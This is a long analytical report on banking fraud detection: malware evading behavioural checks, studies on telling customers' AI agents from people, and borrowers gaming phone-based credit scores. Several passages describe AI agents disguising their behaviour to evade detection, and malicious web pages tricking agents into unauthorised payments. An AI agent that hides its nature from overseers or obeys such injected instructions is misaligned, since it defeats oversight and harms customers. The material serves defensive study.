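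The malware then sends its operators a list of the apps on the phone, and their server replies with the ones to attack. When the victim opens one of these, Herodotus covers it with a fake login page and captures the password. It also reads text messages, including those with one-time codes.

To steal the money, an operator opens the banking app remotely and fills in a transfer. A second cover screen hides the transfer from the victim, but the operator can see through it. The Italian version asks the victim to wait while the bank verifies some information, which also discourages them from calling the bank.

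ThreatFabric observed active campaigns in Italy, where the malware posed as an app called "Banca Sicura" (Safe Bank), and in Brazil, where it posed as a security module from the payment company Stone. ThreatFabric also obtained fake pages for financial firms in the US, the UK, Turkey and Poland, but saw no active campaigns there. According to Guccione (2025), Google said it had found no infected apps on its Play store and that its built-in scanner, Play Protect, was blocking known versions.

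The developer, who uses the name K1R0, advertised Herodotus for rent while still working on it. Criminals who rent such malware don't need to understand behavioural checks. For example, the control panel that K1R0 advertised has a checkbox, labelled "Delayed text", that turns on the random pauses.

### What the pauses achieve

Banking malware often puts the whole text, such as an account number, into a field in one step or pastes it from the clipboard. An operator could instead tap it out on the victim's on-screen keyboard, but a slow connection makes mistakes likely. With either shortcut, all the characters reach the bank's app at once. This is a useful warning sign but not proof of fraud, because some customers paste account numbers too.

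The Herodotus malware splits text into single characters and enters them one at a time, with a random delay of 0.3 to 3 seconds between them. ThreatFabric is confident that this is meant to imitate a person. Other malware pauses to let a slow phone load the next screen, but those pauses don't need to be random.

ThreatFabric doesn't say how the delays are distributed. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is

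(0.3 + 3) / 2 = 1.65 seconds.

With one delay per character, entering a 22-character British or German international account number takes about 22 × 1.65 = 36 seconds. A 27-character Italian one takes about 45 seconds.

Most people type much faster than Herodotus. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of about 36 words a minute among more than 37,000 volunteers who copied sentences on their phones. Typing researchers count five characters as a word, so this is three characters a second, or about 7 seconds for 22 characters. Herodotus's average delay between characters is about five times the volunteers' average, and even its shortest delay is close to theirs.

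People slow down when they copy an unfamiliar number from an invoice, so a careful customer could plausibly take 36 seconds. A simple check that flags only text entered faster than anyone could type would not flag this entry.

A check against the customer's stored profile is harder to pass. The customer in the earlier example had an average gap of 180 milliseconds between keys, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. A gap of 1.65 seconds is

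(1,650 − 180) / 30 = 49 standard deviations

away from that average. Real customers vary more than this one, and a bank may have few examples of a given customer typing account numbers. But someone who normally enters them in ten seconds would still look very different.

The pauses also lack the structure of real typing. People tend to read an account number in groups, so they pause between groups and type quickly within them. Purely random delays don't depend on the characters, so long pauses can fall anywhere in the number. If the values are spread evenly, about three quarters of the delays are longer than a second. The phone's motion sensors may provide another clue, because tapping on a phone shakes it slightly, while Herodotus can enter text on a phone lying still on a table.

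ThreatFabric expects simple timing checks to give some Herodotus sessions too low a risk score, but it expects newer systems that model each customer's behaviour to detect the anomaly. It reports no test of either prediction, and it sells fraud detection. The Record's *New Android malware mimics human typing to evade detection, steal money* repeats ThreatFabric's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

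Herodotus is also far cruder than the laboratory attacks that copied one particular person. Its delays are the same for every victim, and ThreatFabric describes no similar disguise for its taps and swipes. A bank could write a rule to catch this exact pattern, but the rule would stop working if the developer changed the delays.

### RatHat and its AI assistant

In September 2026, Zimperium's zLabs research team described RatHat, Android malware that uses a generative AI model to navigate an infected phone. Menus and labels differ between phone makers and languages, so a fixed sequence of taps that works on one phone may fail on another. *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) reports that RatHat sends the model a text description of the screen, and the model replies with the position of the right button, the exact wording of its label or an instruction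 to scroll.

Accounts differ on how much RatHat depends on the AI model. Arntz (2026) writes in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* that the malware uses the model instead of a fixed script. Cleafy, a fraud-detection company that studied the malware and its control panels, describes a narrower role in *From BlackCat to Panda Workshop*, with RatHat calling Google's Gemini when its ordinary automation fails on an unfamiliar phone or language. Cleafy's account is probably more accurate, since Arntz was summarising Zimperium's research.

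Neither Arntz nor Poireault reports any attempt to fool behavioural checks. Arntz says the varying route makes RatHat harder for some mobile security tools to detect, but those tools look for malicious software on the phone, not for unusual typing or swiping in a bank's app. Poireault writes that the AI model returns the coordinates of a button's centre. If RatHat taps those exact points in a banking app, a behavioural check might spot it easily, because people seldom hit the exact centre of one button after another.

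RatHat also records where the victim's fingers touch the screen and compares the positions with known keypad layouts to work out PINs and unlock patterns. The same recordings could help someone imitate the victim's touch behaviour, as in the laboratory studies, but Arntz describes only the theft of PINs and patterns.

The operators also use AI to choose whom to rob. Cleafy found that the operators' control panel uses a language model to estimate victims' bank balances from their text messages. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* lists another Android trojan, ArcticRAT, which uses xAI's Grok for a similar purpose and to find one-time codes.

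Cleafy has counted nearly 100 separate deployments of RatHat's control panel since April 2026, used against victims in Europe, Latin America and South-East Asia. It takes this as a sign that the developers rent out the malware. It also warns that AI could bring back malware that makes transfers without a human operator, which used to be expensive because criminals had to program it separately for each target. Banks would then face fraud by software that can navigate an app on its own, much as a customer's AI agent does.

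### A second copy of the bank's app

The malware Gigabud has been taking over Android phones since 2022. In 2026 the security company Group-IB found that the malware's operators had begun making their transfers from a copy of the victim's banking app in a separate part of the phone.

The method uses Android's work profile, which normally keeps an employer's apps separate from personal ones. Apps in one profile generally can't see those in the other. The operators first infect the personal profile and steal the victim's login. The bank may detect the malware at this stage but, seeing no theft, take no further action. Gigabud then installs a tool called Vwork, which creates a work profile and puts a copy of the banking app in it. When the operators make a transfer from that copy, it detects no malware in its profile, and to the bank the phone appears to be a new device unconnected to the earlier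 alert.

From February to July 2026, Group-IB observed about 1,469 compromised devices and 1,281 potentially compromised logins in Indonesia. It estimated the losses at roughly $961,000, or about $650 per device. Group-IB calls these figures indicative, and they cover only the activity it could observe.

The evidence shows an attack on malware detection, not on behavioural checks. Arntz (2026) writes in *Android malware creates a hidden copy of your banking app* only that the method could weaken systems that don't connect activity across profiles. The operators still control the phone remotely or run scripted taps, so their behaviour may differ from the customer's. Whether a bank notices could depend on how it stores behavioural profiles. A profile attached to the customer's account would still apply to the new copy of the app, but one attached to the device might have to be rebuilt.

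By using a copy, the operators also lose an advantage of ordinary device takeover, which works through a phone that the bank trusts. The copy has to pass as a new phone. The operators presumably think that a new device attracts less suspicion than a known device with malware on it.

Another trojan, Hirudo, replaces the genuine banking app. ThreatFabric's *Hirudo*, published in October 2026, describes modified versions of eight Indonesian apps from seven banks. Code added to these copies disables the checks that detect tampering, Accessibility abuse and screen capture. Android won't install a copy over the original because the copy lacks the bank's digital signature. Hirudo therefore has to get the original removed first, which gives the victim a chance to stop it.

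There is other malware like Hirudo. Group-IB says in TechRadar's *Hackers observed injecting legitimate banking apps with malicious code* that GoldFactory, the group behind Gigabud, has several tools that bypass app integrity checks.

An attacker who modifies a bank's app to suppress its security checks could presumably also falsify the behavioural data it sends, because the code that measures typing and swiping runs inside the same app. That would be a much more serious attack than adding random pauses, but ThreatFabric presents Hirudo as an attack on security checks.

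### When the customer makes the payment

In many scams, the criminal persuades the customer to make the payment. A caller who claims to be from the bank or the police says the customer's money is in danger and tells them to move it to a "safe" account. Other victims believe they are paying a builder, a landlord or a new partner. Because customers log in on their own phones and type as they usually do, a behavioural check of identity correctly confirms who they are, but the money still goes to a criminal.

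Some malware attacks involve similar persuasion. Gigabud's victims, for example, may install the malware or open their banking app because a fraudster tells them to. In Brazil, a trojan called PixRevolution streams the victim's screen to an operator, who hijacks payments on the country's Pix system in real time, according to Zimperium. If the customer starts the payment and the operator only interferes at the end, much of the session's behaviour is genuine.

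Vendors of behavioural checks look for signs that someone is telling the customer what to do. A coached customer may hesitate before pressing a button, type an account number in short bursts as a caller reads it out, or keep moving the phone between ear and hand. The app may also be able to detect a call in progress. Unlike authentication, this task requires the bank to judge the customer's state of mind. Hesitation is weak evidence of fraud, since people also hesitate when they are unsure of the app, interrupted by a child or about to spend a lot of money.

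There seems to be little independent evidence on how well such detection works. The laboratory studies of imitation don't help, because they tested whether one person could pass for another. Realistic tests are difficult because volunteers who follow a script don't feel the fear or urgency of a real victim, and banks learn about many scams only if the customer reports them. When a bank stops a suspicious payment, it may never find out whether the payment was part of a scam.

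Even a fairly good detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is a scam, and the detector flags 60% of scams and 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it would flag 60 scams and about 10,000 genuine payments, so about 1 alert in 170 would be correct. If the bank used the same detector only for large payments to new payees, and 1 in 200 of those was a scam, nearly 1 alert in 4 would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why it helps to combine signs of coaching with information about the payment.

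### Checking the phone and the payment

A bank needs different checks for these attacks, because the phone and the behaviour it sees are not the same in each case.

| Attack | Phone the bank sees | Behaviour it records | Checks that may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password used on another phone | Unfamiliar | The thief's | Device binding, stored profile |
| Device takeover | The customer's | The operator's or the malware's | Malware detection, stored profile |
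| Copied app in a work profile | Apparently new | The operator's or the malware's | Device binding, detection of the new profile |
| Coached payment | The customer's | The customer's | Checks on the payment and payee |

A banking app can detect malware by checking for known malicious software or for suspicious conditions on the phone. The first method is harder to use against RatHat, because its control panel can rebuild the malware on a schedule, giving each version a different digital fingerprint. Cleafy found that part of RatHat keeps running until the phone restarts, so deleting the malicious app may not be enough to stop it.

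Suspicious conditions are harder to disguise. Group-IB looks for an unexpected work profile, a profile with hardly any ordinary apps, and an app from outside the official store that is installed shortly after another. It treats two or more of these signs as grounds to block a transaction, but doesn't report how many genuine customers this affects. It also advises banks to block transactions whenever an unrecognised app has active Accessibility access. Some disabled customers rely on such apps, so a strict rule could lock them out of their accounts.

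Banks can't simply manage their customers' phones. Smith's advice on ToxicPanda includes blocking apps from outside the official store and reviewing every grant of Accessibility access, but it is for phones that an employer controls.

Device binding ties an account to one phone. When the customer registers, the app stores a secret key on the phone and must later use it to approve transactions, so a stolen password is not enough on another phone. Binding does much less against device takeover, because the key is already on the phone the criminal controls. It should help against a copied app, which would have to register again if it had no access to the original's key. But if the bank approves the new registration with a code sent by text message, malware on the same phone can read the code.

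Integrity checks test whether the app and the phone's software are genuine. Hirudo shows the danger of relying on a check that runs entirely inside the app, because a modified copy can hide what the check would find. Google's Play Integrity service lets a bank verify the result on its own server, which should make a false result harder to produce. Hirudo's copies interfere with that service too, so the bank has to decide what to do when a phone sends no valid result. Blocking every such phone would shut out some customers with old or unusual devices.

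A bank can ask for extra confirmation of risky payments. This works best on a second device, such as a card reader, because malware like Herodotus can read codes on an infected phone and hide the bank's warnings behind a fake screen. The second device also needs to show the amount and payee, or the customer may approve a transfer they know nothing about.

A coached customer may confirm the payment anyway, and the scammer may have told them how to answer the bank's questions. Delaying the payment gives the customer time to talk to somebody else and doesn't require the bank to interpret their behaviour. But delays also hold up genuine urgent payments, so banks have reason to delay only the payments that look most dangerous.

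## Can a bank tell a customer from an AI agent?

A bank can often detect an AI agent that does not disguise its behaviour. In experiments published in 2026, models trained on examples of AI agents recognised almost all of them from their mouse movements, typing or taps. It is harder to find out who sent the agent, because a customer and a thief can use the same one and it will move in the same way for both.

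### Why "human or bot?" is the wrong question

Now that consumers use AI agents, software operating an account is a much weaker sign of fraud. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Neither article gives the number of people who let an agent into their bank account.

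Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, that major US banks have found AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* notes that this breaks the banks' terms of service. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had got into an account without permission. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms.

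A check that separates humans from software doesn't answer the bank's question, as the table shows.

| Who wants the transaction | Who operates the account | Result of a correct check | Is it fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer | Human | No |
| Customer | Customer's agent | Software | No |
| Thief | Thief | Human | Yes |
| Thief | Thief's agent | Software | Yes |

A customer's AI agent can show the same signs that banks associate with malware. Some popular consumer agents, for example, enter text all at once, as banking malware often does. Criminals have also started to use the same technology, as in the RatHat malware, which uses a language model to decide where to tap. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

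A stored profile doesn't solve the problem. If the profile describes how the customer types, the customer's own agent will fail the check. If the bank adds the agent's sessions, the profile will partly describe the agent, and anyone else who uses that agent may match it.

### What gives a browser agent away

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors only on human and bot sessions, then tested how they classified sessions run by an AI agent. The team, most of whom work at the Technical University of Munich, recorded 1,025 agent sessions. In these, Anthropic's model Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common automation tool, to carry out ten web tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and reading a table.

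A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agents as human. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, misclassified 34.5%, and a random forest misclassified 30.0%. The fourth detector, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, classified every agent as a bot because the sessions lacked scrolling data and the usual mouse movement before a click. Choudhary and colleagues call this success coincidental and brittle. That seems harsh, because their own detectors rely on much the same signs.

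They next added agents as a third class. Three types of model, each trained ten times on different samples, then recognised every agent in testing. Each run tested about 154 agent sessions, and a perfect score on that many is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 97.6%. Besides having the new class, these models were trained on examples of agents, unlike the earlier ones. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a two-class detector would catch agents if it were trained to count them as bots. The bank could not then treat a customer's agent differently from a password-guessing script.

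A model using only the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click length caught every agent in the test data and never mislabelled anything else as an agent. When a person uses a mouse, the browser receives a stream of pointer positions before each click, and the clicks vary in length. Playwright can tell the browser to click an element directly, which leaves few or no pointer positions, and its clicks all last about the same time. Agents also pause while the language model decides what to do, then carry out several actions quickly. The team expected this rhythm to identify them and designed four measurements to capture it, but the detector worked just as well without those measurements.

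Imitating human movement failed for the same reason. The team gave agents increasingly human cursor paths and, in 524 sessions, replayed movements recorded from real people. The detectors still caught every agent because Playwright still delivered the clicks and scrolls in its own way.

The team found a single measurement that appeared to catch 100% of agents, but the model using it had labelled every session an agent. Only a third of its alarms were correct, because agents made up a third of the test data. A vendor could hide the same failure by advertising only the share of agents it catches.

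It is hard to say how well the results would apply to a bank. The study covers one language model, one automation tool and no phones. Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents that control a computer in other ways would probably escape their detector. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and those sessions contained no typing or scrolling. The team removed all measurements of both to make sure the detectors weren't just recognising the task, and detection stayed perfect. But solving a visual puzzle probably takes more mouse movement than reading a bank statement, and the rate of mouse movement was one of the two main signals.

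The team simulated the bots by drawing their measurements from bell curves based on earlier research. It argues that the 39.1% figure doesn't depend on this simulation because the humans and agents were real. But the two-class detectors learned to recognise bots from the simulated sessions, so more realistic bots could have raised or lowered the figure.

### More agents, and people doing the same tasks

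Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) made a fairer comparison in *FP-Agent*. At the University of California, Davis, they built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post. Fifty-six students did these tasks on their own computers. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, did the same tasks in about 1,000 sessions each.

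The agents differed from the students in obvious ways. ChatGPT Agent, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser pasted text into fields. Three others typed, but averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 180 milliseconds for the customer in the earlier example. The pointer jumped straight to each target, and the page moved in sudden steps when the agents scrolled.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a session came from a human or one of the seven agents, and to identify the agent. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of each class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 0.82 using details of the browser and computer, such as screen size and fonts. Several agents run in an ordinary browser on the user's own machine,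 so these details may reveal little about who is in control.

The near-perfect score fell when the classifier was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third. It scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on behaviour alone, and between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser details added. Some of the behaviour-only errors probably came from mistaking one agent for another, which would matter less to a bank than mistaking an agent for a customer. A bank that bought a detector trained on shopping sites would face a similar problem until it had collected examples of agents using its own pages.

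An agent could also finish a simple transfer before the classifier reaches its best performance, which took about a minute of activity with both kinds of data and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The bank could hold the payment, but that would not give it more behaviour to analyse if the session had already ended.

Commercial protection was much weaker in the same study, though Wang and colleagues tested only the free version of one product. When they turned on the AI-blocking controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The exception was Manus, an agent from Meta. It is listed in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself.

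### Agents on phones

Bank customers often use an app, which has no mouse pointer to track. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, recorded people and five agent set-ups using 21 apps on one model of Android phone. The apps covered social media, shopping, video, travel and office work, but not banking.

The agents were again easy to recognise. Their swipes were nearly straight and their taps lasted almost no time, whereas a human tap usually lasted 50 to 100 milliseconds. Because they had to wait for the language model, one agent typically took 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another took 50 to 80 seconds. Zhu and colleagues calculated 24 measurements for each swipe, including speed, acceleration and curvature, and trained several detectors on them. The best, another XGBoost model, was at least 99.5% accurate in every group of apps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

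The team wanted to help agents pass as people, so they also tried disguising them. The disguises reduced the accuracy of a simple rule based on how long taps lasted from over 98% to between 61% and 63%, and a simple rule based on the time between actions fell to between 50% and 60%. But the best detector was still at least 94.5% accurate against every combination of disguises. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents can become highly human-like without performing worse, but their figures only partly support this. In one test on travel apps, a disguised agent completed 15% of its tasks, compared with 75% for the undisguised one.

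A bank's results could be better than these if its detectors also used the phone's motion sensors, which the team recorded but left out. Zhu and colleagues say that agents would find it difficult to produce realistic sensor readings. Results could be worse for older customers, because the detectors had little data on how they use a phone. Young men supplied about 62% of the human taps and elderly people only 8%.

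In December 2025, Chinese banks had to deal with Doubao, an AI assistant that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had built into a new phone, the Nubia M153. Doubao could read the screen and simulate taps in other companies' apps. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank blocked its automated operations. Customers had chosen to use the assistant, and ByteDance said it did not make payments or verify identities. According to Zhu and colleagues, the apps' automatic fraud controls treated Doubao's operation of the apps as a possible account hijacking.

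Lawfare writes that the banks could not distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. Blocking was still possible because an app can detect that software on the phone has permission to simulate taps without knowing which taps are simulated. If that is what happened, the banks were reacting to the assistant's presence, not its behaviour. Such a check is quick, but it treats everything the owner does on that phone as suspicious.

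### Recognising the model behind an agent

A bank might also try to identify the language model that drives an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Oxford with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several that anyone can download. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them, and a classifier used these records to guess the model.

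Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.45 to 0.96 across individual models and was above 0.7 for most of them. Timing was the most useful information. Adding random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance.

These results came from models that all ran in the same agent software, the program that shows the model a page and carries out its instructions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the classifier on a different program, its performance fell almost to chance. Training it on both programs brought the average F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A bank would therefore have to collect examples of each model in each program and repeat the work whenever either changed. The classifier was also poor at noticing models it had never seen. In three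 of the four test sets, it rated one unfamiliar model as more familiar than the models it knew.

The study assumes that the website's operator already knows the visitor is an agent, so its method doesn't help separate agents from people. Knowing which model an agent runs on wouldn't reveal the agent's owner either, since a thief can subscribe to the same service as the customer. This information could help a bank notice a change, such as a customer's usual agent running on a different model. But customers may switch models for ordinary reasons, and service providers may switch models without telling them.

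Lugoloobi and colleagues are more worried about attacks on the agent, because a malicious website that recognises the model can choose a trick known to work on it. If the customer's agent also has access to a bank account, the trick could lead to a payment the customer never asked for.

### When agents try to hide

Most of these studies tested agents that did not try to evade detection, or that changed only their movements. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues from Simon Fraser University found that agents that disguised both their browser and their behaviour passed all the checks tested, although the timing between actions remained a possible signal.

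Behavioural detection will probably work best on the agents that pose the least risk to banks. A customer's ordinary assistant has little reason to disguise itself unless banks block it, while a criminal has a strong reason to disguise an agent. A ban may therefore lead some harmless agents to disguise themselves too, which would make the remaining signals less useful.

A few large companies may also end up doing most of the detection of AI agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) argues that reliable detection from behaviour requires large and varied datasets, which favours providers that see a lot of web traffic. A small bank sees only its own customers, so it would probably have to buy the service.

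### Asking agents to identify themselves

A bank can ask agents to prove who operates them, rather than guess from their behaviour. The main method in the detection studies is Web Bot Auth, which uses digital signatures. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. When the agent requests a page, it uses the secret key to sign part of the request, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so copying an agent's name is not enough to impersonate it.

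Security vendors have begun to adopt the method. Cloudflare has a programme for signed agents, and Wang and colleagues report that other bot-detection companies are adding Web Bot Auth to their existing checks. There is less evidence that banks are using it. However, Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, says digital identities for agents could remedy many of the problems.

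Signing is voluntary, and four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied, including Atlas and Comet, did not sign at the time. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that an agent is malicious. A bank could refuse all unsigned agents, but it would still have to recognise them as agents, and a well-disguised one would look like a customer.

A valid signature shows which company operates the agent, but it doesn't prove that the customer consented. If a thief opens an account with that company and gives its agent a stolen banking password, the agent's requests will carry a genuine signature. The signature also doesn't show what the customer asked for. An agent asked to check a balance may move the customer's savings instead, or may follow instructions from a malicious web page.

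To establish consent, the bank needs a separate record of what the customer has allowed. For example, the customer could log in personally, choose an agent and set limits on what it may do. The bank would then give the agent its own credential, linked to the operator's key, and could cancel that credential without changing the customer's password. Behavioural biometrics would still be useful when the customer grants permission, because their behaviour should match the stored profile. The weak point is device takeover, since a criminal who controls the customer's phone might also be able to grant permission.

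Citi already stops outside agents from logging in to accounts or making transactions, but customers can let certain data-sharing services read their account information (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). An agent with read-only access can't steal money directly, but it could still leak information that helps a scammer. Bank of America wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. As with any confirmation, the customer has to see the real amount and payee.

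JPMorgan Chase says it will keep outside agents out of its systems while it builds suitable tools. Its customers can still give agents their passwords, so the bank can enforce this rule only to the extent that it can detect agents.

Banks have a reason besides security to be cautious about AI agents, which could move customers' idle money to accounts that pay more interest. 张 reports in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了* ("AI helps savers earn more, but banks panic") that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual profit. Banks therefore have a financial interest in describing customers' agents as dangerous, even where the danger is real.

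US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to the same article. But officials think legislation may be needed to settle how a customer can authorise an agent and who pays when it makes a mistake.

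## Can borrowers improve a credit score by changing how they use their phones?

Borrowers probably can, if they know which habits raise the score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment in Kenya in which some participants saw the formula behind a phone-based score. They tended to change their behaviour in the direction the formula rewarded, and the formula's typical error rose by 23%. Participants who didn't see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But the researchers paid participants for appearing to have a high income or some other trait and lent them nothing, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about real loans.

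In strategic manipulation of this kind, borrowers really do change their habits, so the data that reach the lender are accurate.

### What there is to game

Borrowers have a reason to change a habit only if lenders use it to predict repayment. At least three studies suggest that everyday digital behaviour predicts repayment, though they measured very different things.

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was in effect a small loan. About 1% of customers still hadn't paid after three reminders, and the shop passed their debts to a collection agency.

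The researchers used ten facts that almost any website can record. These included the customer's device, operating system and email provider, the time of day, and whether the customer arrived through an advertisement. Others were whether the email address contained the customer's name or a number, whether the customer mistyped it, and whether they wrote their name or postal address in lower case. Among customers with a credit-bureau score, the average default rate was 0.94%. The rate was 1.07% for iOS users, 1.79% for Android users, 1.97% for orders placed at night and 5.09% for customers who mistyped their email address.

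A model using the ten facts had a Gini coefficient of 39%, compared with 37% for the credit bureau's score, and a model using both reached 47%. Combining them helped because the two scores had a correlation of only about 10%. The shop had already turned away customers with a predicted default rate above 10%, so the study can't show how well the ten facts would rank the riskiest applicants.

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) studies a South American phone company that was moving customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills. The change gave each customer about $30 of credit a month. The researchers had call and text records for 7,068 customers from before the switch, but not the content of any message. From these records they calculated about 5,500 indicators with a plausible link to repayment. For example, phone use that repeats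 every month may indicate a salary, and someone whose calls are usually returned may have friends who would help in a crisis.

Customers in the riskiest fifth, according to the phone records, were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. Depending on the model, the Gini coefficient was between 22% and 52%, compared with between 2% and 14% for models that used credit-bureau records. This comparison favours the phone data because many of the bureau files were nearly empty. But the test was better than most in one respect, because the company was deliberately lenient in accepting customers and the researchers could therefore see how people whom a stricter lender would have refused repaid their loans.

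Bal, the Revolut data scientist, is the only one of these researchers to use behaviour inside a bank's app. Bal reports a Gini of 36–45% for early repayment trouble and 50–60% for first-party fraud. On data set aside for testing, the figures were 36–39% and 53–55%. The strongest predictors included how regularly people used the app and how often they abandoned applications. In pilots, approval rates rose by up to 8–9%. Bal doesn't give the number of borrowers or the design of the pilots, so outsiders can't judge how reliable these results are.

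| Study | Behaviour | Outcome | Gini from behaviour | Gini from bureau data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Device, email address and details of the visit | Unpaid furniture bill | 39% | 37% |
| Björkegren and Grissen | Calls and texts | Phone bill more than 15 days late | 22–52% | 2–14% |
| Bal | Use of Revolut's app | Early repayment trouble | 36–45% | Not given |
| Bal | Use of Revolut's app | First-party fraud | 50–60% | Not given |

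The rows cover different customers and different kinds of debt, so a higher Gini in one row doesn't prove that its data are better.

Some vendors of credit scores based on phone data, such as Credolab, claim that the way people type and tap predicts default. None of the three studies tested this. Berg and colleagues recorded what customers typed but not their typing rhythm, and Björkegren and Grissen had only call and text records. Bal came closer by measuring how quickly people move through the app, but did not measure the timing of individual keystrokes. The vendors may be right, but there is much less public evidence that typing rhythm indicates creditworthiness than that it can identify a person.

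### How far a borrower would go

To work out how much people would change their behaviour, Björkegren and colleagues start with a simple score, in which the lender multiplies a measure of each habit by a weight and adds up the results. Borrowers want a higher score, but changing a habit takes money or time, or is inconvenient, and each further change is more of a burden than the last.

Suppose that a habit has the weight *b*, and that changing it by an amount *d* costs ½*cd*², where a larger *c* means that the habit is harder to change. The borrower's net gain is

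*bd* − ½*cd*².

One more unit of change adds *b* to the score and costs about *cd*. The borrower therefore stops when *cd* = *b*, which gives

*d* = *b* / *c*.

When there are several habits, *b* becomes a list of weights, *C* becomes a table of costs, and behaviour changes by *C*⁻¹*b*. The table can allow for habits that affect each other. In Kenya, for example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. If the habits don't affect each other, each changes by its weight divided by its cost.

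Take a score with two habits, both with a weight of 2, and let their costs be 1 and 8. The borrower changes the cheap habit by 2 / 1 = 2 and the expensive one by 2 / 8 = 0.25. The score rises by

2 × 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 4.5.

The borrower's total effort is ½ × 1 × 2² + ½ × 8 × 0.25² = 2.25, which is half of the gain. Nearly all of the increase comes from the habit that is easier to change, although the score gives both habits the same weight.

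If changing phone habits were this hard for every borrower, every score would rise by 4.5. The lender could raise its cut-off by the same amount and approve the same people. The borrowers would have wasted their effort, but the ranking would be as accurate as before.

The ranking becomes less accurate when some people find it easier than others to change their habits. Suppose Ann would normally score 10 and Ben 12, but changing a habit is four times as hard for Ben as for Ann. Ann gains 4.5 points and reaches 14.5. Ben changes each habit only a quarter as much, so he gains 1.125 points and reaches about 13.1. Ann now ranks above Ben, though neither has become more or less likely to repay.

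Differences in motive would have a similar effect. In this model, a borrower who values each point twice as much changes their habits by twice as much. Someone who never intends to repay can gain the whole loan, while an honest borrower gains only the chance to borrow. Manipulation could therefore do the most harm to models of first-party fraud, which have the highest Gini in Bal's results. The Kenyan experiment didn't test whether it does.

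Manipulation can even help a lender if reliable borrowers find it easier than unreliable ones do. The effort then helps identify reliable borrowers, much as employers may value a difficult qualification partly because weaker candidates struggle to get it.

### A score that expects to be gamed

A lender that knows the costs can allow for manipulation before it publishes or uses a score. The ordinary method looks at how people behave when they have no reason to change, and chooses the weights that would have predicted the outcome best. Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that should predict best once people have responded to those very weights. If *y* is the outcome, *x* is a person's natural behaviour and *a* is a constant, they minimise the average of

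[*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *C*⁻¹*b*)]².

The ordinary method minimises the same expression without *C*⁻¹*b*.

The adjustment usually reduces the weight on habits that are easy to change. In the two-habit example, gaming a habit adds *b*²/*c* to the score. If the lender halves the weight, the habit's normal contribution to the score also halves, but the gain from gaming falls to a quarter. A smaller weight can therefore keep some of the information while removing most of the gain from gaming.

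A cruder solution is to drop every habit that looks easy to change. The team simulated this approach with its Kenyan data and found that it reduced manipulation but discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. In extreme cases, none of the remaining habits was predictive enough to use.

### The experiment in Kenya

The team worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners. The participants installed an app like those of digital lenders, which were already common in Kenya. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level, location and the use of other apps.

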